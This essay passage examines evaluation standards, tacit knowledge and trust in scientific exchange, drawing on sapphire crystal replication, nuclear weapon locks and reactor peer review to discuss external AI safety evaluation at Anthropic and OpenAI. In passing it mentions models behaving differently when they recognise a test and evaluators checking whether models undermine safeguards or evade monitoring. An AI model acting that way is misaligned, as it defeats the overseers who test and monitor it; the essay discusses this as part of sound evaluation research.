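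Suppose a regulator's rule allows a release only if the model answers fewer than 1.5 percent of requests for dangerous chemistry. The model answered 10 out of 1,000, or 1 percent, so it passes. But if the rule is about people who are trying to get around the safeguards, the right figure is 10 out of 500, or 2 percent, and the model fails.

All three people work from the same requests, answers and labels, and can trace their figures back to that data. The evaluation meets the strict test if they also use it together, for example to decide what the company must fix. It then works as both a repository and a standardized form. If the company published only the 96 percent figure, neither researcher could do this analysis, and the regulator could not apply the rule.

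Now suppose the company installs the stricter filter. The model answers 2 disguised requests instead of 10, but refuses 45 of the 100 harmless questions about the minority religion instead of 30. The overall score falls only from 96.0 to 95.7 percent. The safety researcher thinks the model has become safer, while the ethics researcher thinks it now does more harm to a group it already treated badly. The model passes the regulator's rule on either calculation, because the rule ignores refusals. More data would make these figures more precise, but would not determine how many wrongly refused questions are acceptable for each dangerous answer blocked.

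A form also limits what its users can notice later. Star found that nineteenth-century doctors asked the families of people with epilepsy to record seizures on printed forms. The families added their own explanations in the margins, such as too much hot soup, but the doctors disregarded these notes. If the company's evaluation records only whether the model answered, a polite refusal is recorded the same way as one that accuses the user of extremism.

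### Postponing a disagreement

People who share a label can overlook a disagreement like this until someone has to make a decision. By then, they may have hired staff, built tests and made promises on the assumption that the others mean the same thing. Changing course is then hard, and whoever has the most power can impose their own meaning.

SB 1047 made such a disagreement public. Supporters and opponents both said they wanted safe AI, but this did not settle their dispute over the bill. The California legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. One of his objections was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Wang had found a similar difference between the bill and the White House blueprint. The definition of safety was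 not the only issue, since technology companies also lobbied hard against the bill.

The case for postponing agreement is that useful work might otherwise never start. In 1911 Grinnell warned Alexander that people were turning the marshes of California's San Joaquin Valley into farmland and that most of the water birds there were declining rapidly. If the museum's supporters had needed to agree on its purpose first, they might have missed the best chance to collect those birds.

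The museum lost little from the postponement because its specimens were valuable whatever people wanted them for. Grinnell could use them for his theory and Alexander for her record of California, and neither use prevented the other. Evaluation data can be useful to both sides in the same way if the company keeps every request and answer. A single pass mark is less useful because it already includes a judgment about which errors matter most.

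The museum also never had to make one decision that would settle everyone's differences, whereas a company must either release a model or hold it back. The three users of the evaluation could still start collecting data before they agree on what "safe" means. But before seeing the results, each of them should write down which error rates would lead them to oppose a release. They would then learn of any disagreement while the company could still change the model or the regulator could change the rule.

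## Skills that travel only through contact between people

People can't pass on tacit knowledge through forms, glossaries or test records, because it is know-how that nobody has written down, or that nobody could. They pick it up by working beside someone who has it. In one well-documented case, physicists in Moscow reported a measurement for about twenty years before a Western laboratory could repeat it. For *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) interviewed the Glasgow team that finally succeeded and watched one of its runs. Collins is the sociologist who, with Robert Evans, described interactional expertise.

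### A crystal that rang too long

A crystal rings when something sets it vibrating. Its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. If the crystal vibrates *f* times a second, the vibration shrinks to about 37 percent of its starting size in this many seconds:

time = Q ÷ (π × *f*)

The samples in this case vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 5 × 10⁷ gives a decay time of about 7 minutes, and a Q of 4 × 10⁸ gives about 53 minutes.

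Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, because such mirrors vibrate in narrow frequency bands that are less likely to overlap with the signal. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Q values up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷.

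To measure Q, experimenters hang a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber. They set it vibrating with an electric field, switch the field off and use a laser to track how the vibration decays. Energy can leak into the thread, its clamp or the remaining air. These leaks all lower the reading, and hardly anything can raise it by accident. A low reading may mean a poor crystal or poor technique, so the Western failures did not refute the Moscow claim.

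Western physicists had some reasons to doubt the Moscow group. The group suggested that its crystals might be special ones developed for military use, and the physicists had few contacts who could tell them how far to trust a Russian laboratory. Robert Dicke, a famous American experimenter, had once publicly disputed an unrelated result of Braginsky's. But the Caltech theorist Kip Thorne had vouched for Braginsky for two decades.

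### Trust before replication

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. But the Glasgow team came to believe the Russian result after only a few days in Russia, because of the care and integrity they saw in the work.

Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that was supposed to reach 10⁸. Over three weeks, the Glasgow team tried twenty ways of suspending it and never got above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. The team's leader still did not doubt him, though Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would treat such a sequence almost as disproof.

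Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and the group worked 90 hours in a week. In mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first such result in the West. They then got a similar value from sapphire grown in America, which showed that the high Q did not depend on Russian crystals. By September a member of the Glasgow team had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

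The team trusted the Moscow group before replicating its result, and that trust kept them working through almost a year of failure. Scientists usually expect replication to create trust. Collins calls the underlying difficulty the experimenter's regress. People judge whether an experiment was competent by whether it gives the right result, but they need a competent experiment to find out what the right result is. A team that doubted the Moscow group could reasonably have stopped in January 1999 and reported that sapphire was nothing special.

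This is a single case, and the trusted claim was true. A team that trusted a false claim as strongly would also have kept going and lost years. A visit was not the only possible route either, since Collins mentions that an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire.

### What the visitors learned

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that pass through personal contact:

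| Kind | Why it is missing from papers | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it | Trial runs need only a moderate vacuum |
| Mismatched salience | The two sides pay attention to different variables, so the learner doesn't know what to ask | The thread should be very short |
| Ostensive | Showing works where words fail | How carefully to adjust the clamp |
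| Unrecognised | The expert does something right without knowing that it matters | Parts of choosing and greasing the thread |
| Uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | None, because both groups shared the same scientific culture |

Collins admits that several details fit more than one row. The Glasgow team had been pumping air out for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved that time and saved the best vacuum for final measurements. He also replaced steel piano wire with fine silk, which he greased with lard or by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some of the Scots had skin that didn't work for this, and the team recorded in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used.

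Some of this was already in print. The Moscow group's book recommended a fatty film, "e.g., pork fat", where the thread touches the crystal, and one of its diagrams showed a very short thread. But the book could not convey how much fat to use, and a reader could easily take the diagram for a simplified sketch. *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial that also applies the idea to building nuclear weapons, retells the story as if skin grease were the missing secret, but the team's leader said, "I think the thing that we learned most of all was patience." The Scots used to accept a value once several runs in a morning agreed, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed it.

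Procedures like this can become routine in four ways:

1. People meet, and what was obvious only to the expert becomes obvious to both.
2. The science advances, and someone works out why an unnoticed habit matters and writes it down.
3. The skill spreads through the community by contact, although still nobody can explain it.
4. Someone packages the experiment into equipment that works without the skill.

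Collins also proposes an easy way to improve scientific papers. Authors could state how many months and failed runs the first success took, and how many runs a new sample still needs. A reader who fails ten times would then know whether that is normal.

### Replication in psychology

Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, revisited these claims in another field and era. They followed 16 replication studies, mostly in psychology, that a Dutch programme had funded. They interviewed about 36 researchers and watched six of the experiments in progress.

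The replicators tended to believe at first that they only had to follow the original protocol, but many then had to ask the original authors what it meant. One praised a paper for its detailed reporting, but said that the team could not have repeated its computer analysis of brain scans without talking to its authors. That kind of work is much closer to AI research than greasing a thread is. Other skills were bodily. An assistant who had to put participants under stress learned a "strict and cold" manner by copying a supervisor, who also liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants.

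Collins, who studied physicists, found that scientists negotiate over what a replication means once the results are in. Psychologists did most of this negotiating beforehand, by registering what would count as success. In one project, 98 percent of participants in the original study had behaved as predicted, and the replication team debated whether 75 or 50 percent would be enough before settling on 75.

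This reduced later disputes but did not end them. In one study across several laboratories, the results met the registered criteria at most sites but not all. Some team members then decided the criteria had been too strict, while another insisted on following them. People who write down acceptable error rates before a safety evaluation will probably have similar arguments.

None of this proves that replications fail for lack of skill. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* looked at a large project that repeated published psychology studies. All but a small group of the replications that the project had rated as needing at least moderate expertise found effects close to zero. The replicators may have lacked the skill, but difficult experiments may also produce more false findings in the first place.

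### Getting a model to show what it can do

The nearest equivalent in AI safety is elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and number of attempts that bring out a model's full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that models that fail a task when given only a question often succeed with better support. In 2024 tests, the elicitation method affected results much more than the model version did on some tasks where the model acted on its own.

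The number of attempts alone can change a tester's conclusion about whether a model can do a task. If a model solves a task on 5 percent of independent attempts, a tester who tries once will probably report a failure. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

As with sapphire, an unskilled tester will more often underestimate a model than overestimate it, because most mistakes lower the score. There are exceptions, such as when the model saw the answers during training. A mistakenly low Q would only have led the physicists to overlook a promising material, whereas a mistakenly low score on a test of dangerous abilities can make an unsafe model look safe.

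Testers also face mismatched salience, in which two teams can describe their tests honestly but leave out the setting that made their results differ, because neither knew it mattered. Test scenarios have many such settings. After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that designing the scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom".

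Even skilled testers may lack tests hard enough to find a model's limits. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did too well for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities. The results were consistent with a roughly normal advance over earlier models, and METR was more confident of this because Anthropic shared a little extra evidence.

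Interpreting ambiguous results also takes judgment. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. People who had built and tested those models would be better able to judge between these explanations than someone with only the scores.

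### How often anyone repeats a safety finding

Little is known about how many safety findings would replicate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* notes that independent replications are uncommon in AI generally and that researchers have little incentive to break a published result. It recommends that safety researchers make hostile replication by several teams their default. Until more people attempt replications, a short list of known failures is not evidence that the findings are sound.

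Published reports often lack the details needed to replicate the work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with a checklist of reporting criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. Developers also reported the same benchmark in different ways, so their scores on it may not be comparable.

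Most of these gaps are what Collins calls concealed knowledge. A company could fill them by publishing more, without hosting visitors, although it may have good reasons not to describe a weapons-related test in full.

### Whether code and AI agents leave anything tacit

AI researchers have an advantage over the Glasgow team. Two laboratories can work on exactly the same open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so neither has to wonder, as with crystals, whether the other had a better one. Released code also preserves choices that its developers made without noticing, such as a default setting, so it passes on some unrecognised knowledge. And an AI agent can repeat an experiment hundreds of times, which makes Checkhov's kind of patience much easier to supply.

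This argument is strong for results on open models with complete code, but weaker for the most capable models, whose developers mostly keep the parameters private. Code also usually contains only the version that worked. A newcomer can't learn from it which of the many other versions failed, or which setting to change first when the method fails on a new model.

Evidence from AI agents is mixed. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent called Faraday that reproduced claims from several papers. It failed in several other cases where its developers were confident that the original result was rigorous and honestly reported, so they don't treat its failures as evidence against the papers. This is another case of the experimenter's regress, with the agent in the Glasgow team's position. The failures could be due to missing information or to the agent's own limits,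 and better agents would overcome those limits.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested automated researchers on ten known kinds of misbehaviour in models. The comparison group was 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety and a paper on the relevant failure. All the tasks had a public benchmark or an automated scoring tool, so somebody had already decided what to measure. According to the paper, its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

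Tacit judgment seems most likely to remain important in deciding what to measure. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Models have improved since June, so this result may already be out of date.

AI can also absorb know-how that papers leave out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes a virology test whose questions often rely explicitly on tacit laboratory knowledge, and on which expert virologists average 22.1 percent in their own specialties. A model that does well on it has absorbed many things that a novice would otherwise learn at the bench. But a question with a written answer can only test what somebody could put into words, so it is better at testing for concealed knowledge and mismatched salience than for skills like judging by eye how much grease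 a thread needs.

Biologists have had a similar argument about laboratory kits, which are a case of Collins's fourth route. A background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention suggested that kits and online communities were letting less skilled people do work that once required long training. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* objects that this view ignores skills people learn by trial and error or from a master. AI safety probably depends less on such bodily skills than biology does, because so much of its work is text and code.

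### Evaluators inside companies

Placing outside evaluators in a company resembles the exchange of visits between Glasgow and Moscow. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model from outside misses too much. A model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. The danger also depends on the company's procedures and norms, such as how staff respond to a warning, and these are hard to judge from outside.

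METR's access to Anthropic has grown. For a review in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools.

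OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups. Their terms, taken from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the statements quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, differ widely:

| Group | What it examines | Some of the terms |
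|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is also planned | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
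| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions.

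Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps hearsay out of the reports. But evaluators also learn from these conversations which anomalies the engineers worry about, and that kind of tacit judgment is hard to attest to. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

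### What evaluators can pass on

Deeper access has so far come with heavier redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto under the new terms. Yet in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other AI developers.

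METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore have a result they can't reproduce, as the Glasgow team did in 1998, but unlike that team, they haven't spent a week in the laboratory.

METR's access still gave the public some information. In August, Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked out from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR needed only the document for this, but its later assessment, which included about fifteen staff interviews over eleven weeks, depended more on personal contact.

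The contact that builds understanding can also weaken independence. SE Gyges (2026) flatly answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

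The sapphire case gives this criticism some support. The Glasgow team kept its trust through weeks of failure and a mistake about the crystal, and an evaluator who trusted a company that much might excuse a warning sign. The team eventually tested its trust by measuring an American crystal for itself, and the result could have shown that the trust was misplaced. A second group with no social ties to the company could provide a similar check on embedded evaluators by learning their methods from them and repeating the most important tests. The company would have to let the embedded evaluators teach what they had learned, including some of what it now redacts.

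## Scientific exchange between Cold War rivals

When the Glasgow physicists needed help with a crystal, they invited a colleague from Moscow. Nuclear weapons engineers from rival states need their governments' permission to meet, and much of what they know about safety is closely connected to what they have to keep secret. Some exchanges happened anyway. In December 1962 an American official publicly described a new lock for nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt the idea. When Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with such locks twenty years later, the United States refused.

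### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming or launching a nuclear weapon. It is meant to stop thieves, rogue officers and allies acting on their own. Other devices protect against accidents such as fires and crashes.

The need became obvious around 1960, when American nuclear weapons were kept ready for use on allied airfields in Europe. Inspectors found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. He said he would shoot the pilot if the aircraft tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the inspection team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

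*Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (Executive Office of the President, 1962) contains the options that Jerome Wiesner, the White House science adviser, gave President Kennedy for fitting locks to these weapons. Kennedy ordered the work that June. Military leaders had resisted because a faulty lock or a missing code could make the weapons useless in a war. One argument that won them over was that they could spread locked weapons across more sites, making them harder for an enemy to destroy.

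The earliest locks were simple combination locks. Their electromechanical successors used a four-digit code and interrupted the circuits that armed the weapon. Four digits give 10,000 possible codes, so a thief could try them all in about 28 hours at ten seconds each. Later models therefore shut down after too many wrong guesses, and the longest codes have 12 digits.

The main problem was that a thief with time and tools might wire around the lock, not that he might guess the code. From 1961, engineers at the Livermore laboratory in California worked on a design that would make the weapon permanently unusable if anyone tampered with it. Engineers have to build such a lock into the bomb rather than add it to a finished one, which requires detailed knowledge of how the bomb works.

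### Why some devices require trust between engineers

Every nuclear power has reason to want its rivals' weapons to be safe, since an accidental or unauthorised explosion anywhere could start a war. Yet the United States has helped some countries make their weapons safer and refused others. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) explains the difference partly by the technology itself. For a simple device, sharing the idea can be enough. Once engineers know that a coded switch in the arming circuit is practical, they can design their own.

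Complex devices are harder to share for two reasons. Much of the skill is tacit, as Collins found with sapphire, so engineers from both countries have to work together. Their conversations can also stray into the design of the weapon. The country giving help risks revealing its own secrets, and the country receiving it has to describe its weapons in enough detail to get useful advice. Engineers who have worked together for years know which questions they can ask, and their governments have some evidence that they will stay within those limits.

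France and the United States found a way to reduce this risk in the early 1970s. French scientists described their work on locks, and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track, so the Americans never had to hand over a design. Even such limited answers can reveal a lot, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one option from 1,024. The method also relied on the two countries being allies.

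### Four cases

Ding tests the argument on four attempts to share American technology:

| | The United States shared it | The United States withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | Soviet Union, 1961–63; Pakistan, 1998–2003 | No case |
| Complex technology | Russia, 1994–2007, after engineers had built up trust | China, 1990–99, before they had built up enough |

The main American disclosure to the Soviets was a speech in December 1962, when John McNaughton, the US Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the new locks on US nuclear weapons at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at Pugwash, a series of informal conferences on arms control. The Americans did not need to share blueprints, because the Soviets only had to learn that such locks were possible and that the Americans considered them worth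 having.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might seize some of its arsenal. The United States secretly spent about $100 million on basic help, including helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training, as the New York Times revealed in 2007. It did not supply advanced locks for the weapons, because American lawyers objected and Pakistani officials feared the locks would hide a switch that let Washington disable the weapons.

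That fear was reasonable, because a lock that ruins the weapon when someone opens it is also very hard for its new owner to inspect. Night-vision goggles don't have this problem. American officials later said they believed Pakistan had developed its own coded locks, which fits the claim that the basic idea can be shared without the hardware.

Russia received more sensitive help. American and Soviet weapons scientists got to know each other in 1988, when each side measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other's test site. After the Soviet Union collapsed, their laboratories began working together directly. The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement followed in 1994. Scientists from both countries worked on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on ways to verify disarmament. They agreed on security rules beforehand and discussed procedures and general techniques rather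 than the designs of particular weapons.

The China programme involved nine visits over the decade, but the two sides confused each other's terms and had not finished a joint glossary when contact broke down. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which is an obvious source of such confusion because weapons engineers need different devices for each. In 1999 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the programme ended soon afterwards.

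### How well the cases support the argument

The Americans shared the idea of locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviets, but the evidence that it changed Soviet practice is indirect. According to the nuclear weapons researcher Podvig (2025), early Soviet weapons had no such locks, which came "much later". Soviet commanders relied on keeping warheads in storage and checking orders against codes the General Staff had distributed in advance. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that the Soviets never had locks of their own and showed no interest when Americans approached them in 1971, but a former Soviet general implied that they did have technical controls at some point.

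A long delay would not prove that the speech had no effect. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, the US defense secretary learned that many of America's smaller nuclear weapons still had no coded locks. Even installed locks may not have been used as intended. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the US Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied that anyone ever used such a code to enable a missile. Historians still disagree about how the Americans used their locks, so it is not surprising that Soviet practice remains unclear.

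It is also difficult to say which technologies are simple. The coded lock in the Soviet case counts as simple but later coded locks count as complex, which makes sense because engineers had buried them deep inside the weapon. But anyone who classifies the technology already knows whether the transfer happened, which could influence borderline decisions. A fairer test would have someone rate each device from a technical description without knowing which country asked for it.

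The United States was the sender in all four cases. This makes them easier to compare, since American law and institutions were roughly constant, but other countries may share technology differently. Russia's ties with China offer a possible test. Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, after decades of hostility. Two years later, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, suspected that Russia had helped China with coded locks. If they were right, Russia had shared a complex technology with a former enemy after very little time to build trust. But the suspicion remains unconfirmed, and some older Chinese scientists had already worked with Soviet colleagues in the 1950s.

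The main alternative explanation for the China case is political. American officials may have refused because they feared espionage and criticism from Congress, regardless of how well the engineers got along.

### The China programme from inside Los Alamos

The most detailed evidence for this explanation comes from Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start its programme with China. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes contacts that began long before Ding's case. Chinese physicists visited Los Alamos in 1978, and some later worked there for months at a time. In 1982 Agnew, by then a private citizen, toured China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, and he passed the request on to Washington.

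Officials at the US Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. This was a weak reason, because the treaty prohibits helping countries without nuclear weapons to build them, and it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested a bomb before 1967. The legal objection was stronger for Pakistan, which does not have that status.

The refusal counts against Ding's argument if China wanted only a basic lock, because the case would then fall in the empty cell of the table. But the basic idea had been public for twenty years, so the Chinese scientists presumably wanted engineering help, which would make this another case of complex technology.

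By 1994 Hecker and colleagues had concluded that China kept its weapons safe mainly through careful handling. The designs appeared to lack some protections, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident. Chinese scientists were interested in working on weapon safety. Hecker recommended starting with ordinary science, where trust is easiest to build, and including weapon safety among the other topics.

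The US State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six parts of the government oversaw it, and scientists had to coordinate with those officials on all their contacts. According to Hecker, Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with China's weapons researchers as a result. All this happened years before the Cox report, so the report can't be the reason the programme was so narrow.

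Hecker's account makes it harder to separate the effects of trust from those of politics. Los Alamos had been in contact with Chinese scientists for sixteen years before its programme with China began, and with Russian weapons scientists for six years before the 1994 agreement, so length of contact alone can't explain the different results. But much of the Chinese contact was about basic physics, while Washington allowed the Russian laboratories to work on more sensitive subjects. Politics may have determined how much trust the engineers could build.

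The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had carried out about 45. American and Russian scientists worked as peers, but Chinese scientists had more to learn than Russian scientists, so the same conversation could give them a greater military advantage.

Trust between the scientists did not remove all secrecy. In October 1994 Hecker spent a week with the leaders of China's weapons programme, who were open about many sensitive subjects. During that week, without Hecker's knowledge, China carried out a nuclear test to develop more advanced warheads.

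Hecker used to direct one of the laboratories under suspicion, so he has an obvious interest in defending the exchanges. But an official panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reached a similar conclusion in 1999. It found that China had obtained secret American weapons information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up China's weapons programme. The panel still advised the government not to abandon scientific contacts, because they could help with safety and nonproliferation.

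The attempt to restart the programme failed because the two sides could not agree on the wording of a letter. Around 2004 the Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The head of the American weapons laboratories' parent agency could get officials in Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The Chinese would not drop the condition because the Cox report had also hurt the reputations of China's weapons scientists. Many people in China had come to believe that the scientists owed their achievements to stolen designs.

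### What continued without the weapons laboratories

Cooperation on protecting nuclear material did much better. From 1984, American laboratories trained Chinese specialists to measure and track nuclear material. Five of them had completed long visits by 1994, and this group laid the foundation for China's safeguards system. After the Cox report, this work resumed through China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material.

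Measuring and accounting for nuclear material is complicated, and the Chinese specialists learned much of it through personal contact, as Ding's argument predicts. But this work reveals little about how to build a warhead. The example suggests that secrecy was a bigger obstacle to sharing than complexity. Ding's four cases can't easily separate the two, because the complex devices were also closest to weapon designs.

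A simple idea could also take years to be accepted. When Hecker began to discuss nuclear terrorism in 2004, Chinese colleagues understood the concept but replied that it was mainly a foreign problem. Persuading them to prepare for it took several visits and workshops.

*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford University took up some of this work from 2014 to 2020. Because Stanford was not part of the government, it could talk to people from the Chinese weapons programme without first settling the dispute over the letter. Its workshops covered nuclear terrorism and methods of risk analysis, and built on relationships that had survived the end of the laboratory programme.

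Such contacts continue on a small scale. In July 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, held a track-two dialogue (talks between experts who don't formally represent their governments) with Chinese partners. They met at a nuclear security centre near Beijing that the United States and China had opened together ten years earlier (NTI, 2026). Strategic competition has since derailed official talks on the subject.

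When the Chinese government cut off contact with the American laboratories over the Cox report, the United States lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese weapons programme. The break did not isolate China's weapons scientists, who were still cooperating with Russian laboratories in 2020. Hecker found that this cooperation focused on science relevant to nuclear weapons, with little sign of work on safety or on controlling nuclear material.

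### British lasers in Moscow

Fusion researchers had an easier task, because governments had lifted most of the secrecy around their field in 1958. Ten years later, Lev Artsimovich's group at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow reported heating plasma, an electrically charged gas, to about ten million degrees in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. This was far better than Western machines had managed.

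Many Western physicists doubted the temperature the Soviet group reported. The group had inferred it from the plasma's magnetic effects, and a small number of very fast electrons could have distorted the result. Artsimovich invited physicists from Britain's Culham laboratory to check it with a method they knew better.

In 1969 the British team took about five tonnes of equipment to Moscow. They fired a laser into the plasma and measured the light that bounced off its electrons. Moving electrons change the light's wavelength, so hotter plasma spreads the light over a wider range of wavelengths, in proportion to the square root of the temperature. The measurements confirmed the Soviet claim. Princeton's fusion laboratory soon converted its main machine into a tokamak, and other laboratories built their own.

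In the sapphire exchange, the Glasgow team had to learn a Russian technique before it could check the Russian result. During the fusion visit, the British team used its own instruments while the Soviet scientists ran their own machine, so neither side had to master the other's skills first. A low reading would have embarrassed the whole Soviet programme, and Artsimovich's willingness to take that risk was a reason to take the claim seriously even before the measurements were complete.

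The method depended on both sides meaning the same thing by temperature, even though they disagreed about whether the plasma was hot. An independent test can't settle a dispute about AI safety in the same way if the two sides disagree about what counts as safe.

### Reactor operators as one another's reviewers

Companies and state enterprises that run nuclear power plants built a more permanent exchange. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl showed them that one badly run plant could turn the public against all the others. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

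The association began by arranging visits between plants in the East and the West. Regular peer reviews followed in the early 1990s. In each review, a team of experienced staff from other operators spends a few weeks at a plant, watches people work and interviews them, then tells the managers where the plant falls short of good practice. The team can notice things that no manual mentions, such as whether control-room staff take minor alarms seriously.

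The reports are confidential, which makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes but means the public can't see whether a plant has fixed its problems. Reviews did not prevent the disaster at Fukushima in 2011, although the plant's owner belonged to the association. Afterwards, the association made its reviews more frequent and broadened them to cover severe accidents.

It is hard to know how many accidents the reviews have prevented, because many Soviet-designed plants also received new equipment and stricter regulation in the 1990s. But the programme has lasted more than thirty years, much longer than the exchanges between weapons laboratories. One reason may be that operators in different countries seldom compete for the same customers. A better-run plant in Ukraine took no business from a plant in France, and it reduced the chance of an accident that would harm both.

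### What applies to AI

The distinction between simple and complex technology applies fairly well to AI. A company could tell a foreign rival in one sentence that two people should approve any copying of a model's parameters. But a monitor that looks for signs of deception inside a model may work only if its designers know how the company trained that model. To help a rival adapt the monitor, engineers might have to discuss methods that both companies want to keep secret.

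RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of permissive action links to suggest that the United States may be safer avoiding technical cooperation and concentrating on subjects such as incident reporting and rules for managing risk. It also says that contact between experts now can be critical to cooperation later.

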